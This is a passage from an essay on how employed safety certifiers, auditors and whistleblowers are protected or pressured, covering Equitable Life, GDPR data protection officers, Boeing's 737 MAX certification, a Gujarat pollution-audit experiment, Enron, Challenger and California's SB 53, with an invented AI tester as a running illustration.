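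The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate, and his 2004 report blamed mainly the society itself and only secondarily its regulators. For much of the 1990s, Equitable had told its members that their policies were worth more in total than the assets behind them. Roy Ranson was its appointed actuary from 1982 to 1997, and from 1991 he was also its chief executive. If he had thought the management reckless, his duty as actuary would have been to warn the board and then tell the regulator. But the board relied on him to understand the figures, and reporting the management would have meant reporting himself. In 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, decided that letting him hold both posts had been maladministration.

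At Equitable, unlike at Watts Bar, no manager had to put pressure on the expert, because one person held both roles for six years. The post was meant to protect judgment on the assumption that the expert and the manager were different people who might disagree. Accounts of Equitable usually focus on a weak regulator or an overconfident chief executive.

Sir Derek Morris, an economist, then reviewed the whole actuarial profession for the Treasury. In his final report in 2005, he found the profession inward-looking, with technical standards that were often weak or ambiguous and too little scrutiny of members' work. Boards had also tended to accept actuarial advice without challenging it. On his recommendation, an independent body took over setting technical standards. Freidson wanted colleagues to judge one another's work, and actuaries had the authority to do so but had not used it enough.

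The financial regulator had already abolished the role of appointed actuary at the end of 2004. It made directors responsible for valuing the liabilities and divided the actuary's work between two posts, one to advise on risks and the valuation, the other to advise on the fair treatment of policyholders who shared in profits. Neither holder could be chairman or chief executive, and the second could not sit on the board. The auditor also had to consult an actuary from outside the company. The new rules gave no single expert as much influence as Ranson had held. They made clear that the insurer's actuaries were advisers and left the decision to the directors, whom the regulator could hold to account.

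### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, created the data protection officer, an adviser with unusually strong protection. Public authorities must appoint one, as must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law but no licence, and may be an employee or an outside contractor.

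The officer advises the company, monitors whether it obeys the law, and deals with the national data protection authority. Article 38 forbids the company to instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. If the officer thinks a new system for tracking customers is illegal, the company can still switch it on. The officer can contact the authority, but only the authority can ban the tracking. The company, not the officer, is liable if it breaks the regulation.

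In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that had dismissed its data protection officer in a reorganisation to outsource the work. On its own, Article 38 of the GDPR might have allowed the dismissal, since the stated reason had nothing to do with how the officer did the job. But German law permits an employer to dismiss an officer only for a reason serious enough to justify immediate dismissal, and the court accepted this stricter rule. It added that national law must not prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacks the necessary abilities or fails to do the work. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled the dismissal invalid.

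The court considered conflicts of interest in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). An officer at the company also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees, and the company removed him as officer. The court held that an officer may not hold another role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must apply this test case by case, and the German court later found the two roles incompatible. A similar test would have disqualified Ranson in 1991, because a chief executive decides the things the appointed actuary has to check.

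In 2023, data protection authorities in 25 European countries or regions surveyed organisations and their data protection officers about the post and received more than 17,000 replies. Most were encouraging, but the authorities also found officers who lacked resources, had conflicting duties or could not report to top management. The encouraging answers deserve some caution because the respondents knew that the same authorities could fine them.

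### What makes a refusal binding

| | Qualified Person | Senior reactor operator | Appointed actuary (until 2004) | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company go ahead without the holder? | No, every batch needs a certificate | Not at the controls | Yes, except in distributing profits | Yes |
| Standard for the decision | Registered specifications, with some discretion | Detailed procedures, and a general duty to be conservative | Valuation rules, and broad judgment about fairness | Legal rules, many of them open to argument |
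| What the regulator does | Inspects, and can close the factory | Licenses the holder and fines the plant | Relied heavily on the actuary's reports | Can ban the activity itself |
| What the holder can lose | The right to certify | The operating licence | A practising certificate | The post, but no licence |
| Protection from dismissal | Regulator must hear of a sudden replacement | General protection for nuclear workers | Regulator had to hear of it | Ban on dismissal for doing the job |

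The data protection officer has the best protection from dismissal but no veto, while the Qualified Person has a veto and hardly any special protection. A ban on dismissal makes unwelcome advice safer to give, but the company may still ignore it. An employee has a veto only when a rule makes the next step unlawful without their agreement. The other features affect whether the employee will use the veto and whether the company will respect it.

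Other things being equal, an expert will also find it much easier to withhold a signature than to halt work already under way. A batch stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person signs for it, so the product is held back if that person hesitates. At Watts Bar the heating had already begun, and hesitation let it continue. To stop it, the operators would have had to interrupt their colleagues' work and delay a plant whose output is worth something like a million dollars a day.

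A precise standard helps the expert in an argument, because the manager has to dispute a specific number. When the standard is vague, the employer can dispute the standard itself, as TVA did when it told the NRC that TVA's own rules on conservative decisions were only guidelines on general principles and that the regulator should not enforce them. The NRC cited TVA anyway, but proposed no fine for that violation. Equitable's bonuses were supposed to respect policyholders' "reasonable expectations", a phrase in the insurance statute that Parliament never defined, and Ranson's view of what it meant largely prevailed. However, a precise standard also limits what the expert may object to. Tomas could not properly refuse a compliant batch on the ground that he had come to doubt the medicine itself.

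Each veto also depends on a regulator that will punish a company for bypassing it. The EU's inspectors can close a factory, so a plant manager is unlikely to ship products without a certificate. Equitable's regulator relied on the actuary's reports when it should have checked them. Regulators that rely on company staff, as America's aviation regulator did with Boeing's employees, may find out very late that the staff have not felt free to object.

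A personal licence has more mixed effects. Someone who could lose their livelihood has good reason to be careful and a respectable excuse for refusing, but also a reason to hide a mistake. The incomplete log and the shift manager's false statements at Watts Bar fit that pattern, although the people involved may have cared as much about protecting the plant or its managers. A regulator that wants honest reports has to treat promptly reported errors much more gently than hidden ones.

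If Ines, the invented AI tester, had Tomas's powers, the model would stay unreleased until she signed, even though her five colleagues were willing to accept an extra filter. The model scored 27, above the limit of 20, so it would have failed its specification, and even she could not excuse the eight doubtful tasks. But a regulator approved Tomas's specification, whereas Ines's company wrote its own limit and could raise it to 30 before the next launch. Her signature would then certify only that the model met whatever limit the company had chosen.

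## What happens when a company employs or pays the people who certify its safety?

The government sets safety limits for aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot loosen them before a launch. In the United States, however, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the work of deciding whether a new aircraft meets those limits. These employees act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Auditors are slightly more independent because they work for separate firms, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the firm.

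### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. The FAA has done so for more than fifty years, and aviation regulators in other countries do the same. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the American system changed. The FAA used to appoint individuals, known as designated engineering representatives, some of whom were consultants and others employees of manufacturers. Boeing paid its engineers who held this appointment, but the FAA had chosen them, and a named contact at the agency oversaw their work.

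A 2005 rule, which took full effect four years later, let the FAA give this authority to a whole company. The company sets up an internal unit under an Organization Designation Authorization and appoints the unit's members itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists were receiving too many enquiries. Members could still contact the FAA to clarify a technical point about one of its documented methods, but they had no open channel for raising concerns.

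Boeing paid the engineers under both systems, but the new rule changed who appointed them and whom they could easily talk to. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both told the *Seattle Times* that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, and nobody has compared the quality of certification before and after the change. But the account fits Freidson's model, in which a credential protects an expert only if somebody other than the employer grants it.

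### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a new Airbus model by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

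The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep new or critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international team of aviation regulators later found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated those too. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

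Members of Boeing's unit knew things that might have changed the FAA's mind. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have required more certification work and pilot training. Boeing told the committee that those at the meeting had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. Early in the MAX programme, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several members of the unit knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA.

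In 2016 members also asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received false sensor data, both of which were central to the two crashes. Boeing staff reviewed the first question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. They largely dismissed the second, and neither question reached the FAA.

No rule obliged the members to pass any of this on. An internal FAA review, which the agency drafted after the first crash and never finished, concluded that Boeing's conduct over MCAS had complied with the regulations. The House committee treated this as proof that the regulations were flawed, which is hard to dispute. But the finding also makes the MAX a less clear example than people often suppose. Some of Boeing's certifiers noticed the danger and raised it inside the company. They asked whether pilots could control the aircraft, but accepted an answer about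 whether it complied with the regulations.

Leaving Boeing's payroll would not have been enough to protect them. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists' objections to Boeing designs, in one case over the MAX's rudder cables and in another over the 787's lightning protection.

### What Boeing's own survey found

In November 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing asked the members of its unit about "undue pressure". Of the more than 520 who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived it, four-fifths of them more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert on the same system.

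Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Presumably they did, but an employee who knows how to report pressure can still expect to be punished for doing so.

Some 200 people who certified Boeing's aircraft for the government said in the survey that they had felt pressure from the company. The share across the whole unit may have been lower than among those who replied, because about two-thirds did not answer and people with a grievance may have been more likely to. One of Boeing's slides also uses the phrase "potential" undue pressure, which is broader than an order to sign. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme said in interviews that they had known about it and did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

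### A ban on interference

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's certification work. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning other duties that conflict with that work. The FAA must now approve each new member, and a company may not forbid members to talk to FAA staff. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA, even if it doesn't ask, about any system that, like MCAS, can operate a critical flight function without a pilot's command.

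The act also set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing. The panel was already reviewing the company when a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The panel reported 27 findings the following month, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that employees who checked the aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

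Boeing had reorganised its certification unit by then, and the panel thought the new structure was better. But the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) explains that this structure still left openings for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing lays off first. A law against threats does little to prevent retaliation through the ranking, because a manager who moves a stubborn certifier 40 places down hasn't threatened anyone and can usually find another reason for the decision.

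In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came more than two years after Congress had banned interference. However, the member apparently refused at first, and the FAA found out.

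The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing, whose authorisation it renewed for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. It had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

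Boeing's case cannot show what its engineers would have reported if someone else had controlled their careers. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to answering that question for pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

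Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator measurements of air and water pollution. The scheme already included many of the usual safeguards against conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed degrees in subjects like chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report.

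Nobody believed the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this type of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

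Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
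| Smoke-particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit in the independent checks | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of smoke-particle readings exceeded the limit, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have preferred figures slightly below the limit, which were low enough to clear the plant but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but a cluster of readings just below the limit remained, which shows that some false reporting continued.

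Better auditors might have volunteered for the better-paid work, which would have made the reform look more effective than it was. The researchers could test this because 9 audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. A firm could have sent different teams to different plants, but its management, certification and professional obligations were the same.

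The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these varied so much that a change of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, could exceed the entire legal limit. Nearly all the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Honest reports changed what factories did because the regulator was willing to act on them, and the dirtiest plants improved most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator cut off a plant's utilities or warned it of closure in most cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for a small breach.

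Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Only the accuracy bonus started later, and reported pollution jumped when it did. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomize its timing. The experiment lasted two years, and auditors and checkers might learn to collude in a permanent scheme. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

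### Arthur Andersen and the audit committee

Financial auditors belong to a much stronger profession than Gujarat's pollution auditors, with demanding examinations, state licences and a long tradition of independence. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was part of this profession and was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's central group of accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

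Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from the managers of companies listed on American stock exchanges. A committee of independent directors must now appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The act also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although Duflo and colleagues note that three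 former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this.

So the company still pays, but a different part of it does the hiring. This arrangement makes sense for accounts, because the directors represent shareholders, who lose money when profits turn out to be false. It would do less for pollution, because a false reading saves a factory's shareholders money and harms people downstream, whom the directors don't represent. Most dangers to the public are more like pollution than false accounts, at least until an accident is large enough to hurt the company.

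The PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent of those it inspected in 2024. These figures overstate how often audits go wrong, because inspectors choose risky audits and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Still, changing who appoints the auditor has not ensured careful work.

### Did the norms fail, or the conditions?

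The clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, where the auditors' qualifications, licences and formal duties stayed the same while the terms of their work changed, and most of the false reports disappeared. If dishonest character had been the main cause, the same firms would have cheated at plants audited under the new terms as well as at those audited under the old ones.

Norms could still matter. Under the old system, an auditor who insisted on proper measurements had to charge more than rivals who made up the numbers, and then gave the client worse news, so honest firms would have struggled to find work. The new fee may have persuaded cynical auditors to behave, or it may have let conscientious ones do the honest work they already wanted to do. The experiment's results don't distinguish between these effects. Freidson, who thought that service to the public depended on such conditions, would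 have expected some of both.

At Andersen, Carl Bass held to a professional norm, but Enron got around it by complaining to his superiors, who risked losing a large client. A stronger code of ethics would perhaps have done little more than give Bass another rule to cite to them.

Some psychologists doubt that integrity could solve the problem. Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, however hard they try. If so, an honest auditor may shade a judgment without noticing. Gujarat's auditors invented laboratory results deliberately, but unconscious bias is plausible where the evidence is open to interpretation. That is another reason to change who hires and pays auditors.

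The 737 MAX is a harder case, because paying the certifiers from outside Boeing would not have changed how they saw their job. Members of Boeing's unit thought their whole job was to check whether anything broke a requirement, and that norm was too narrow. A doctor who saw a patient in danger would almost certainly speak up even if no regulation required a report. But doctors learn that wider duty in schools and associations that their employers don't run. Boeing's certifiers belonged to a unit that existed only inside Boeing, so the company was the main place where they could have learned a broader norm.

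### Why regulators delegate anyway

There are good reasons to delegate certification to manufacturers. An engineer who has spent ten years on one flight-control system knows things about it that a visiting official could not learn in a week. The FAA could not have replaced Boeing's 1,500 certifiers with 24 engineers, and to hire hundreds more it would have had to compete with Boeing for the same people. The safety record also gives delegation some support. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. The House committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record also came mostly from aircraft that had been in service for years, so it was weak evidence about a new system like MCAS.

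The shortage of outside expertise is probably worse in AI, where people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems largely by building them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which compares the MAX with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. They still want someone other than the developers to pay evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on other ways to pay outside assessors.

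Insiders' expertise is a good reason to let them run the tests, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide where they rank for lay-offs or control their contact with the regulator. The regulator doesn't have to repeat every test, either. In Gujarat, checking a fifth of the readings was enough, alongside the other reforms, to change what auditors recorded. But the checkers had to be as competent as the auditors, and a regulator that delegates testing for long enough may have no one left who can check the results.

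Gujarat's methods would need changes to suit Ines, the invented AI tester. Random assignment worked there because dozens of audit firms could do much the same job at hundreds of plants. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a tester may need months to learn how one works. For such complex cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time. Repeat testing would be easier to adopt. An outside laboratory could rerun a random fifth of Ines's 100 tasks, including some of the eight her employer wants to drop, and send the results to someone other than her manager.

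## What protects an employed expert who objects?

Boeing's certifiers asked colleagues their questions about the 737 MAX and accepted the answers. The engineers who doubted the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets went further and told NASA, the customer, not to launch.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and rubber stiffens in the cold. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast before the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued their case again. But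 a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly gave the presidential commission investigating the accident his own memos, including one from July 1985 that warned of loss of life. Thiokol didn't dismiss him, but afterwards it kept him away from NASA, and colleagues avoided him. He went on sick leave in the summer of 1986, never returned, and later lectured on engineering ethics. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and the company moved him to a lesser job after he testified.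 He ended up leading the redesign of the joint after members of Congress threatened Thiokol's NASA contracts, a threat that protected him more than any rule about engineers did.

### Why courage was not enough

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and recommended flying again, and NASA approved the recommendation through its normal procedures. Because nothing worse had followed, the engineers and NASA came to treat damage that the design did not allow for as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

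On her reading, the people in the teleconference followed the rules, and no one knowingly traded safety for schedule. In NASA's engineering culture, the engineers had to back their argument with numbers, and they could not show at what temperature the seals would fail. Their coldest flight had leaked the most soot past a seal, but a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. According to Barkett and colleagues' summary, pressure to launch on schedule had by then gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that people urging caution had to prove a launch unsafe instead of others having to prove it safe.

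The presidential commission judged Thiokol more harshly. It concluded that managers had overridden their engineers to "accommodate a major customer", which is a clear case of market control. The two accounts overlap, since a manager anxious to keep a customer may sincerely come to share the customer's opinion. The commission also found that data linking O-ring damage to cold already existed. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers' charts that night had left out most of the undamaged flights, so the pattern was hard to see.

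If Vaughan is even partly right, a remedy that depends on individual courage addresses the wrong problem. Such a remedy is meant for cases where somebody knows a decision is wrong but is afraid to say so. Boisjoly did speak up, and the managers who overruled him thought the launch was safe. He needed a rule that cold weather outside past experience meant no launch until somebody proved it safe, and a person outside the chain of command who could settle the dispute. His courage was still of some use after the accident, because his memos helped the commission establish who had known what.

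### A professional duty to speak

Engineering already had such a duty on paper. The code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. But most engineers in American manufacturing are unlicensed because states generally exempt them, so no licensing board can discipline them for staying silent or support them if they object.

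The duty did not protect three engineers who worked on BART, San Francisco's new rail system, in 1972. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee doubted that the automatic train controls were safe. When they could not persuade their managers, they went to a member of BART's board, who made their concerns public. The board sided with management, and BART dismissed all three in March. In October, a few weeks after the system opened, a faulty component in the controls sent a train through the barrier at the end of the line in Fremont, injuring several people.

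The engineers sued. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers filed a brief arguing that every engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer who fires an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract. No court ruled on the argument, because the three engineers settled for a total of $75,000. They had also weakened their case by at first denying to their managers that they were the source. The institute gave them an award in 1978, too late to help them find new jobs.

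### A duty to report upward

Lawyers who work for companies have a more precise duty. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, their client is the organisation, not the executive who gives the orders. A lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company must normally report it to a higher authority there, up to the board if necessary. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose confidential information outside the company, but only as much as is needed to prevent substantial harm to the company. A separate rule covers public safety and permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

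After Enron, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, made a similar duty compulsory for lawyers who deal with it. Since 2003 they have had to report evidence of a serious violation to the company's chief legal officer, and then to independent directors if the response is inadequate. The SEC also proposed requiring lawyers to resign and notify the agency if the board ignored them. Lawyers objected, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

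If a manager says that going over his head is disloyal, an expert with a duty to report upward can answer that the duty requires it. The duty also makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer who is dismissed for reporting must try to make sure that the board hears of the dismissal.

However, a court can treat an expert's professional duty as a reason to give the expert less protection. Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer of Gambro, an American distributor of kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of defective dialysers, and the company dismissed him. Balla went to the federal drug regulator, which seized the equipment. When he sued, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that he had no claim for retaliatory dismissal. It reasoned that lawyers must report such dangers anyway,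 so the public did not need the law to protect lawyers who did. The ruling left Balla to bear the loss of his job for trying to protect the public, though other courts have since been more favorable to company lawyers.

### A formal channel for dissent

The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, lets its staff file a written "differing professional opinion" when they think the agency has made a mistake. A small panel, including a member chosen from a list the employee proposes, reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who must answer in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive and ask for the documents to be published.

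Michael Peck, the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on those faults. The panel disagreed, Peck lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. He may have been wrong, so the outcome doesn't show that the channel failed. People who had studied the question gave him reasons, and outsiders could read both sides' arguments.

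Thiokol's engineers had no such procedure. Their objection reached NASA's middle managers by telephone, but the officials with final authority over the launch never heard of it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upward outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. In the invented case of the AI tester who would not sign, such a procedure would force the company to explain in writing why dropping eight tasks was sound. It might not help much within two weeks, because the NRC's review of Peck's objection took more than a year. A channel for urgent disputes would need a rule that the company cannot launch the product until it has answered the objection.

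### A ban on retaliation

None of these arrangements stops an employer from firing the objector afterwards. American employers may fire most staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so Congress has banned retaliation separately in different industries. Since 1978 federal law has protected nuclear workers who report safety violations or refuse to take part in them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules.

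Under both laws, an employee must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, within 180 days. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that the employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. If the employee shows that the report contributed, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. After OSHA decides, either side can ask for a hearing before a department judge. If the department takes too long to reach a final decision, the employee can go to federal court.

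On paper this favours the employee, but few employees won in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the American law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from that period. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 per cent of those that went to a hearing. Many lost on legal points, such as missing the 90-day filing deadline or working for a subsidiary that was not itself listed, before anyone decided whether the employer had retaliated. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline and brought many subsidiaries under the law.

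Even so, the win rate has stayed low. Across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA has in recent years upheld about 1–2% of complaints, and roughly a fifth have ended in settlements. These figures understate how much the laws help, because employers with weak cases tend to settle and some complaints deserve to fail, but the odds are still poor for someone deciding whether to risk a career.

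*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost important responsibilities. These named employees were few. Many of the cases also predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the 82 per cent figure reflects what whistleblowers faced before the act more than what they face under it.

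Money seems to affect who reports. In the 2010 study, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. The SEC has run a similar reward programme since 2010, and Koivula and Koch, writing for a website on the EU's AI Act, credit it with more than $6.3 billion in penalties. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that when American states raised unemployment benefits, workers filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces. Their finding fits Freidson's claim that independence needs a secure living. Rewards would be hard to copy for warnings about AI, because a warning early enough to prevent harm may produce no fine to share.

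Even if a ban on retaliation worked perfectly, a company could still ignore an expert who objects, just as it can ignore its data protection officer.

### The law for AI employees in late 2026

California was the first American state to pass a whistleblower law specifically for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The section reproduced by FindLaw bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The burden of proof shifts to the employer much as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the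 reports with directors every quarter.

The law defines both covered employees and catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

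The gap would leave Ines, the invented tester, without clear protection. She is surely a covered employee, but she fears that an unskilled person will use the model to break into a water utility. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act leaves out attacks that a human directs, however large. If Ines told the Attorney General that the model could help someone poison a city's water by taking over the pumps, she would have to show that her report fitted some other category.

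Her second route may be more useful. SB 53 requires the larger companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the government. If her company's published framework includes the limit of 20 tasks, a release at 27 is probably illegal, and she can report it without estimating how many people might die. Staff can use this route only if their company's framework sets precise limits.

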